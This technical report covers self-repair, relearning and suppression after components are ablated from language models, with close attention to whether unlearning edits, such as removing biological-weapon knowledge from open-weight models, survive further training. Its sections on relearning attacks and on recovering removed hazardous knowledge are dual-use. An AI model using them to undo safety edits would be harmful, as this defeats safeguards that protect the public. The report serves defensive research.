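# Predicting whether a neural network will recover an ability after part of it is removed

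## What it means for a network to lose and regain an ability

Recovery is the return of an ability that a neural network lost when someone switched off or deleted part of it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network whose weights developers set by training it to predict text. It learns much of what that text contains, and developers sometimes want to remove some of this afterwards, such as knowledge that would help a person make a biological weapon. Such a removal is a safety edit. Whether the edit lasts matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download the model and train it further.

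*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small subnetworks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. REX adds new experts to a finished model, trains the model further to gather hazardous knowledge in them, and then deletes them. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 48.4 points lower without the new experts than with them, while its score on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points. A further light edit removed some of the remaining hazardous knowledge.

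Such scores do not prove that the knowledge is gone, because further training may bring it back. Jin and colleagues gave the edited models another 250 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary training. The REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The best rival method, which adjusts the model's existing weights and deletes nothing, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. The gap between the two methods grew from about 12 points to more than 35. However, the REX procedure reattaches the removable experts for this later training and cuts them out again before release, so its result bears more on training that the developer controls than on training by a stranger who has only the released model.

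Could anyone have forecast the difference from the edited models alone? Knowing how these models produce an answer makes it easier to see what such a forecast would involve.

### How a transformer adds up its answer

Modern language models are mostly transformers. Later work on removal builds on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP transforms the information at a single position.

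Each head and MLP computes a result from the vector it receives and adds that result to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts this sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the tokens with the highest logits.

The addition has a useful consequence. Let C₁, C₂ and so on stand for the outputs of the model's components, meaning any parts that a researcher can remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the logit of the correct next token as

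logit ≈ w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + b

where w is the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's score and b is a constant. (The sum is approximate because the model also rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits.) Each term is the direct effect of one component, that is, what the component itself adds to the correct token's score. A component can also matter indirectly, by supplying something that later components read.

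Removing a component deletes its term from the sum and slightly changes the residual stream that every later component receives, so the later components' terms may change too. Sometimes these changes make up for the loss. They can also cause downstream breakage, in which intact components perform badly because an earlier one is missing.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablation means switching off or replacing the output of a chosen component, or deleting its weights. A running model still needs a value in place of the original output, and researchers choose among several substitutes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common ones. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, drawn at random. For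 example, the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". To resample-ablate an attention head, a researcher runs the model on a different sentence, stores that head's output and inserts it into the run on the original sentence.

The choice of substitute value affects how much function appears to be lost. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can do harm. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to study, but it can also "spoof" later components by feeding them a false or incoherent signal. To separate the two, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. Since a constant also carries no information about the input, any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled outputs must come from spoofing. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the least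 damaging constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation, so most of the apparent loss of function came from disturbance by the inserted value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual intuition for why zeros do so much damage, which is that they can push the inputs to later components outside the range seen in training, even when the ablated component had nothing to do with the task.

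If an ability was lost partly because the zeros that replaced the removed part's output disrupted later layers, a little retraining may restore it just by letting those layers adjust.

Permanent deletion usually amounts to zero ablation. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) removed units from a small image classifier by setting all their incoming weights to zero. Deleting an expert from a mixture-of-experts model is different, because the router then uses the next expert in its ranking instead. To prepare for this, REX trains the original experts on general text with the new ones masked out.

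### Self-repair, relearning and suppression

An observer who sees an ability return, or fail to leave, may be looking at any of three things.

Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, without any change to the weights. Later components respond to the altered residual stream and partly compensate for the missing component. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. They found it in several families of language models, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Some of the components involved are backup components, which matter little in the intact model but considerably more once another component is removed. If self-repair undoes a safety edit, the developer can see this as soon as they test the edited model, because it still answers. If the tests show that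 the ability is gone, the developer has ruled out full self-repair, at least on the questions tested.

Relearning is recovery through further training of the weights. Meyes and colleagues deleted filters (small pattern detectors) from an image classifier and then retrained it. Most of the lost accuracy returned within a single round of retraining, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer. But they retrained it on the original training set of 1.2 million labelled images, so the network could have learned the task afresh. The result shows that the remaining parts of the network were able to do the task, but gives little evidence about whether they had kept any of the old ability.

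An ability is suppressed when it no longer shows in the output but its basis remains in the network. Suppression is easy to mistake for removal. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict criterion for telling them apart. A fact has been removed only if the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer is zero. For example, an edit has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the edited weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the true year been 1949.

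Nobody can directly check whether a large model still holds knowledge that an edit was supposed to remove, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They take a set of unrelated facts targeted by the edit, retrain the edited model on some of them, and ask it about the rest. Knowing the date of one event does not help in guessing the date of another, so correct answers about the remaining facts must draw on something still in the weights. They applied the test to three methods of unlearning, which is training or editing a model so that it loses chosen knowledge. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had remained in the weights. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test can miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in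 a separate part of the model.

Suppression is a state of the edited model, and relearning is one way the model can regain an ability. The two can occur together, because retraining often reveals a suppressed ability while also teaching the model something new. A rise in score after retraining can therefore reflect both knowledge the model kept through the edit and knowledge it gained from retraining.

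### What a test on a frozen model can reveal

Tests on a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed during the test, can measure self-repair, which by definition involves no change of weights, but they can never show relearning. They can sometimes reveal suppression if testers rephrase their questions, search for prompts that draw the answer out, or look inside the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach with J-Access, a measure that searches the intermediate layers for traces of the missing answer.

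Tests of whether a model still has an ability can mislead in both directions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a prompt found by automated search can supply answers to the model. One such prompt raised an unedited model's score on WMDP-Bio from 39.9% to 53.8%. Deeb and Roger note that probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) find little in some unlearned models that still reveal the knowledge under hand-crafted prompts.

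Tests on the intact model can miss backup components. Suppose head A does some job and head B would take over if A were removed. Ablating B alone changes nothing, and neither does ablating a head unrelated to the job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues formally that measuring one component at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. A developer who deletes every component that looks important may therefore leave the backups in place.

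### Measuring how much came back

One common measure is steps to recovery, the number of training updates an edited model needs before it passes some threshold. Song and colleagues, for example, count the updates until the model's average probability of giving the right answer is half the original model's.

The number of steps to recovery means little without a comparison. In an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), models edited to hide a secret string regained it after one to three updates of training on the secret itself. The unedited model took two, so the edits added little or no resistance. But when the retraining text covered the same domain without including the secret, one of the edited models stayed far below the recovery threshold for all fifty updates. The number of steps therefore depends on both the model and how it is retrained. It is also an unreliable guide to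 what the weights contain, since Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

Excess recovery asks instead how far the model's return exceeds what the retraining would have achieved anyway. It requires a control model: a comparable model that never learned the removed material and then receives the same retraining. The definition is

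excess recovery = (edited model after retraining − control model after retraining) ÷ (original model − control model after retraining)

A value of 0 means the edited model did no better than one that never knew the material, and 1 means it returned to its original level.

In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 80% on a test of hazardous knowledge and the edited model scores 30%. After the same retraining, the edited model scores 65% and a control model scores 40%. Excess recovery is (65 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.625.

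The raw figures overstate the evidence that something survived the edit. The edited model lost 50 points and regained 35, or 70% of the loss, by rising from 30% to 65%. But a model never trained on the material reaches 40% from the retraining alone, so only the 25 points above that level count as evidence. The size of this correction depends entirely on the control, as the table shows for the same edited model and the same rise.

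| Control model after retraining (hypothetical) | Raw rise of the edited model | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 points | 0.70 |
| 40% | 35 points | 0.625 |
| 60% | 35 points | 0.25 |
| 65% | 35 points | 0 |

The formula deliberately omits the edited model's starting score because an edit can push a model's score below that of a model that never knew the material, for instance by making it favour wrong answers. If the edited model in the example had started at 20%, its raw rise would have been 45 points, but it would have ended with no more knowledge than in the original case. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) similarly notes that the gap between scores before and after retraining is hard to interpret when methods start from different accuracies.

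Controls do improve in practice. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a language model that predates the test, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about, evidently because the questions shared patterns that helped it guess. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check with randomly generated birthdays, and the untaught model never scored above 31.2%. How much a control improves depends on the test, so it has to be measured.

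Excess recovery can also be negative. After retraining in *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a type of handwritten digit produced fewer of those digits than a control did, while generators that had unlearned a facial attribute produced more faces with that attribute than their control did. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

The main obstacle is getting the control. If the removed knowledge is about invented authors, a developer can train a second model without them. If it is biology that a large model learned in its original training, a true control would require repeating that training without the hazardous text. A proper figure for REX would need a copy of Qwen3.5 trained this way. Researchers often use other comparisons instead. Song and colleagues, who do have a control, subtract its rate of recovered answers but do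 not divide. Deeb and Roger divide by the original model's score after retraining and subtract nothing, so lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test count towards their 88%.

### Why look at brains

Neural network researchers took the practice of removing parts to see what fails from neuroscience, as Meyes and colleagues recount. Neuroscientists valued it as causal evidence, because if damage to a region consistently produces a particular deficit, that region is necessary for the function. A brain scan of a healthy person can't establish this. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) presents this advantage as the reason to borrow the method for language models. Neuroscience is also relevant to recovery, because doctors and experimenters have followed patients and animals for weeks or months after an injury and have developed ideas about who recovers and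 when.

This report uses four terms from that research. A lesion is damage to a limited region of a brain or, by extension, a network. Diaschisis is a loss of function in intact brain regions connected to a damaged one. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* traces the idea to the neurologist Constantin von Monakow in 1914. Remapping is a change after injury in what part of the brain responds to a given input or drives a given movement. *Against cortical reorganisation* argues that such changes do not explain why people regain movement after a stroke. A critical period is a limited time in which experience or training has unusually large effects. In the classic case, described in *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*, covering one of a cat's eyes has a lasting effect on its visual cortex only around the age at which its eyes open.

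It is unclear whether any of this applies to language models, and there is reason for caution. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five small language models and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They compared it with 6,000 responses from people with and without the condition. The models showed every symptom the researchers looked for, but in proportions largely unlike those of human patients. Brain research can suggest what to look for after an ablation, but each suggestion needs to be tested on networks.

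## Experiments that remove one part from a frozen model

Researchers first found self-repair by accident, while working out how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to finish a sentence, such as the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple, with the name that has appeared only once. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

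Wang and colleagues traced the last step of the answer mainly to three of the model's 144 attention heads, which they called name-mover heads. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to the correct name and copy it into the residual stream, which raises that name's logit. Heads in earlier layers reduce their attention to the repeated name. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

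Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name-mover heads with averages taken over sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name appeared twice. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected, because other heads were now supplying the correct name. They picked the eight of these with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name-mover heads.

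The behaviour of these eight in the intact model gave only a weak hint of what they would do. Four already looked much like name movers, but two attended equally to both names and two mostly copied the wrong one. (*Conditional Co-Ablation* later found that the known backups rank near the bottom of GPT-2 small's heads when researchers ablate each head alone, and near the top once the name movers are gone.)

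Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step and so favours networks that still work with parts missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla type. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole layer at a time and recorded how the direct effect of each later layer changed.

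McGrath et al. (2023) expected ablating a layer to lower the logit of the model's favoured answer by more than the layer's direct effect, since ablation would remove the layer's own contribution and might also damage later layers that relied on it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. The late MLP layers, which tended to lower the favoured answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

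For ablations in the middle of the network, the responses from attention and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention produced most of the response to ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs produced almost all of it.

Dropout may still encourage self-repair, but this result shows that self-repair can occur without it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training itself might occasionally break parts of a network, so that networks able to tolerate breakage do better. They did not test this conjecture.

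### Copy suppression

The negative name movers explain part of the repair in GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Copy Suppression* what the main one does on ordinary text. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word has just appeared. The negative head attends back to "love" and writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", leaving "war" as the better answer. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

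In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict a word from earlier in the text, which causes the negative heads to suppress that word. Ablating the name movers therefore also removes most of the suppression, so the correct name's logit falls by less than the name movers had contributed. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads.

Backup heads work differently. They copy the names they attend to, and the name movers' output normally reduces their attention to the correct name. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. The part of the name movers' output they respond to is less clear. When the researchers removed the direction that encodes the predicted name from that output, most backup heads barely changed, so the signal must lie elsewhere in the output.

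### Measuring self-repair head by head

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads while models read ordinary text, using a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for larger ones such as Llama-7B. Written out, their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

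Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. Ablating the head reduces this effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. This included heads in the last layer of Pythia models, even though no later head or MLP could compensate for them.

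### Repair by rescaling

The explanation lies in a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. This step is called LayerNorm. If an ablation changes S to S′ and no later component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

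where "logit" is the original logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. A head with a large direct effect often writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it tends to shrink the stream. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains, including the rest of the support for the correct token.

Small changes in scale matter because the whole logit is usually much larger than one head's share of it. In a hypothetical case, the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

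Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. The figure is rough because some tokens gave such extreme ratios that the researchers limited each ratio to the range 0 to 100% before averaging. They note that the result might partly reflect rescaling that exceeds the head's entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens.

The results also depend on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on every token under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

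### Repair by anti-erasure

Self-repair can also happen because a later component stops canceling part of an earlier one's effect. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to that component's output by subtracting 0.7, leaving a combined contribution of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the early component, the neuron's −0.7 may disappear as well. The logit then falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, which counts as 0.7 of self-repair even though no other component has taken over the ablated component's function.

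Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression produces the same effect in attention heads, and the late MLP layers in the Hydra experiments also behaved this way. Rushing and Nanda further traced much of the MLP response to a few neurons at a time. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect.

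However, the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a given head on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and most of those shifts cancelled out. Knowing which neurons repair a head on one prompt is therefore little help in predicting which will repair it on another.

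### Later heads that do the unfinished work

The iterative inference hypothesis is a broader reason to expect self-repair. It holds that many layers each reduce the error in a provisional answer carried by the residual stream, so heads in several layers may be able to perform the same function. The first capable head that receives the cue performs the function and changes the stream so that later heads don't repeat it. If that head is missing, the cue stays in the stream and reaches the next capable head.

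Backup name movers fit this description fairly well. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes move names on ordinary text, without any ablation. The heads also start moving names in IOI sentences when researchers feed them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally receive. Some heads contribute less when researchers add the head's own output to its input, as one would expect if that output signals that the task has already been done.

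But the hypothesis does not cover every head, and Rushing and Nanda call it speculative. They mention anecdotally that self-repair does not seem to occur for two common types, previous-token heads and induction heads. Previous-token heads carry information from one token to the next. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, predicting B after A if the text has already contained A followed by B. Nearly every prompt may require these basic functions, and models may have particular heads dedicated to them. If that is right, a developer could predict self-repair by checking whether other heads can do the same job, but so far the only evidence for this rule is a few informal observations.

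### How far these results allow prediction

Compensation is fairly regular when averaged over many prompts. McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed. At layer 23 of the Chinchilla-type model, this line accounted for 92% of the variation between prompts. The slope was below one for every layer after the thirteenth, so compensation was usually incomplete.

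Recovery is much harder to predict for a single head on a single token. Pythia-410M made up for nearly all of the loss of the same head on some tokens and almost none of it on others. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. On some tokens, the model compensated for more than the head had originally contributed, so it did better without the head.

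The response can also make the damage worse. When ablating a helpful head causes breakage downstream, similar to diaschisis in brains, Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair is negative. For example, if a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.8 when the head is removed, self-repair is −0.3. If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, however, a negative value indicates ordinary repair. The measure adds up all the responses, so repair in one place can hide breakage in another, and a result near zero may mean either that nothing responded or that two large responses cancelled. Rushing and Nanda did not study breakage further.

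The depth of a removed layer is a rough guide to whether the network will recover. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined tabular foundation models, which are transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a middle or late layer led to clear self-repair, but later layers did not recover from the loss of an early one. Ablating early layers also did large damage in the Chinchilla-type model. However, those layers have almost no direct effect, so a measure based on direct effects gives little evidence of whether anything compensated for their removal.

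### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Some researchers suspect that self-repair is poor evidence of how models normally work, because an ablation can put the residual stream into a state that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda raise this concern about their own results. They at first assumed that models contained machinery for repairing themselves, but then found that part of the effect is a by-product of ordinary rescaling. They advise avoiding zero ablation where possible, because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

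*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual estimate of a component's importance, obtained by replacing its output, combines the effect that passes through the component itself with a set of interaction terms. These terms reflect how much that effect depends on the state of other components, and they grow with the distance between the original output and its replacement. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, they made some components look irrelevant and others look more important than they were.

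Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the repair is opposition that was present before the damage, rather than a reaction to it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually turned down these neurons' signal, from its normal strength through zero to the strength it would have had for the opposite answer, rather than only deleting it.

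This separates two accounts of self-repair. In the simplified model that McGrath and colleagues used to illustrate the idea, the later component works like a switch, contributing nothing while the earlier component behaves normally and the full amount when it doesn't. Ahmad and colleagues found a gradual response instead. Over the range they tested, a later component's contribution E to the verdict was close to a straight line,

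E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal (1 is normal, 0 is removed and −1 is reversed), γ is the component's sensitivity to it, and "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is zero. Lines fitted to three settings of λ predicted the results at settings in between, with R² values from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a sensitivity reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of them, so they contributed more to the correct verdict as the signal weakened. GPT-2 small gave a similar result on IOI, where seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, all with negative sensitivity.

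This account also applies to components that look idle. If *own* is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes 0 in the intact model (0.4 − 0.4) and 0.4 after the signal is removed. It would look like a dormant backup, even though its sensitivity to the signal did not change.

Components also oppose each other in models with nothing ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and strengthened as training continued.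 It was also absent from GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so it cannot account for all self-repair.

These findings support much of the objection. What looks like a response to damage often seems to be ordinary behaviour that ablation exposes, and there is little evidence that models contain mechanisms whose purpose is repair. However, the objection matters more to someone trying to understand the intact model than to someone editing it. A developer who deletes a component to remove an ability will release the altered model, so the edit has failed if the ability remains for any reason.

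If the opposition already exists, a developer may also be able to measure it before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues compared the weights that the main neurons use to write to the residual stream with the weights that later components use to read from it. The closer the match, the more sensitive the later component tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The comparison predicts which components will respond most, but not how strongly they will respond. The evidence also comes from a single task and from components that the researchers chose because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

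### Newer and larger models

Self-repair also occurs in newer models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports it among attention scores, which determine where a head attends, in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison across model sizes. The researchers tested six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, on IOI sentences. In each model they ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name, the counterparts of GPT-2's name movers. Ten heads in one model may contribute far more than ten in another, so they adjusted each ablation to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. This usually meant removing several heads at once.

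They then accounted for the difference between the contribution removed and the fall in the logit difference at the output:

fall at output = contribution removed − suppression released − change in other components − rescaling

The table gives the results in logits. A negative fall means the model's output favored the correct name more strongly after the ablation. The last column gives the share of the removed contribution that the rest of the model compensated for.

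| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Change in other heads and MLPs | Rescaling | Fall at output | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
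| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. Most of the drop occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. In the 410M model, most of the repair came from released copy suppression, but in the next two sizes almost all of it came from other heads, so the drop is not due to a single mechanism weakening as models grow.

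Rescaling contributed little in most of these models, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues measure the gap between two names' logits. Rescaling multiplies both logits, and the gap is smaller than either one, so it changes by less. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling contributed little, at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but their intervention replaces a signal instead of deleting it and does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

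Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models repair less because smaller ones overshoot. In the four smallest models, the preference for the correct name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls back. In the two largest, it is highest at the output. A model that overshoots needs more suppression later, and an ablation can release that suppression. This explanation is plausible for the 410M model but does not fit the next two sizes, which also overshoot but got almost none of their repair from released suppression. The overshoot also disappears if one compares the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name.

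The larger models still respond to damage. In the 12B model, 34 heads accounted for 90% of the increases in support for the correct name, compared with a single head in the 1B model. When the researchers held those 34 heads at their normal outputs, the drop in the final output grew by 0.30 logits, although the net change across all the remaining heads had been only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of the help, but they have not tested this.

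The trend partly holds for other kinds of damage. With the weights of the retrieval heads stored at very low precision, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia's 410M model to 91% in its 12B model. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Removing a random half of the eligible heads instead produced no steady trend in repair with model size.

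*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes larger models as extreme cases of compensation. Ablating the five heads that its behavioural test picked out had an effect of only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Both models have fewer than a billion parameters, so these results don't conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who found full repair in that range. The small effects are also weaker evidence of compensation than a full accounting would be, because the five heads may have contributed little to begin with.

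Factors other than size also affect repair. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the same size, though they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who tests an edit on a small model may overestimate how much a larger one will compensate. However, they tested only one task on one trained model of each size, and their largest model is far smaller than today's leading systems, so it is unknown whether repair keeps declining beyond 12 billion parameters.

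## Experiments that remove several parts together

Removing a backup alone changes little, so researchers have to remove several parts together to find it. In an invented example, component A adds 2 logits of support for the correct answer. Component B adds the same 2 logits only when A is missing. Component N is unrelated to the task.

| Components removed (hypothetical) | Support for the correct answer |
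|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| N | 2 |
| A and N | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |

Removing A, B or N alone leaves the support at 2, so all three look irrelevant, even though A provides that support in the intact network. Only removing A and B together shows that either one can provide it.

Gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a slight change in a component, fail in the same way for B. The support equals 2 × [a + (1 − a)b], where a and b are 1 for a working component and 0 for an ablated one. While a is 1, the term containing b is zero, so a slight change in b has no effect.

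The proof behind conditional co-ablation (CoAx), a method for finding such backups, generalises the example. It constructs a dormant backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score computed from only those three measurements can distinguish them. The proof does not rule out that other facts about the intact model could help, such as the weights that connect two components.

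### Measuring how much a component's effect grows

A CoAx user first specifies a primary set, which for a safety edit would be the components the developer plans to delete. The method then ablates each remaining component u twice, once in the intact model and once with the whole primary set already removed:

score(u) = size of u's effect without the primary set − size of u's effect in the intact model

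The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero because it doesn't change the model's predictions. In the example, N scores zero, and B scores highly because removing it has no effect at first but causes a loss of 2 logits once A is gone.

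The growth in a component's effect is a sum of interactions. For one primary component A and one candidate B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

which is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 in the example. With two primary components, A₁ and A₂, B's effect grows by I(A₁, B) + I(A₂, B) + I(A₁, A₂, B). The last term is whatever part of the triple removal's effect the single effects and pairwise interactions leave unexplained. Three primary components give seven terms, and the number roughly doubles with each further one.

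CoAx measures the total interaction without computing each term separately, so it needs little compute. Scanning all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one graphics processor. However, positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a low score does not prove that a component is unrelated to the primary set.

Measuring only pairs is even riskier. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives an example with three inputs, each useful only when the other two are present. In this example, one family of pairwise scores is zero for every pair.

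Interactions can even make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Presumably some of the other 118 heads pushed the output toward the wrong name once the circuit was gone.

### The name movers and their backups

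The CoAx experiments tested the method on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified three primary name movers and eight backups. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the incorrect name's on these sentences. The table shows how far that margin fell.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
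| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

A developer who tested the two groups separately would conclude that neither mattered much. Removing both groups together still left about half of the margin, so other heads besides these eleven also support the correct name.

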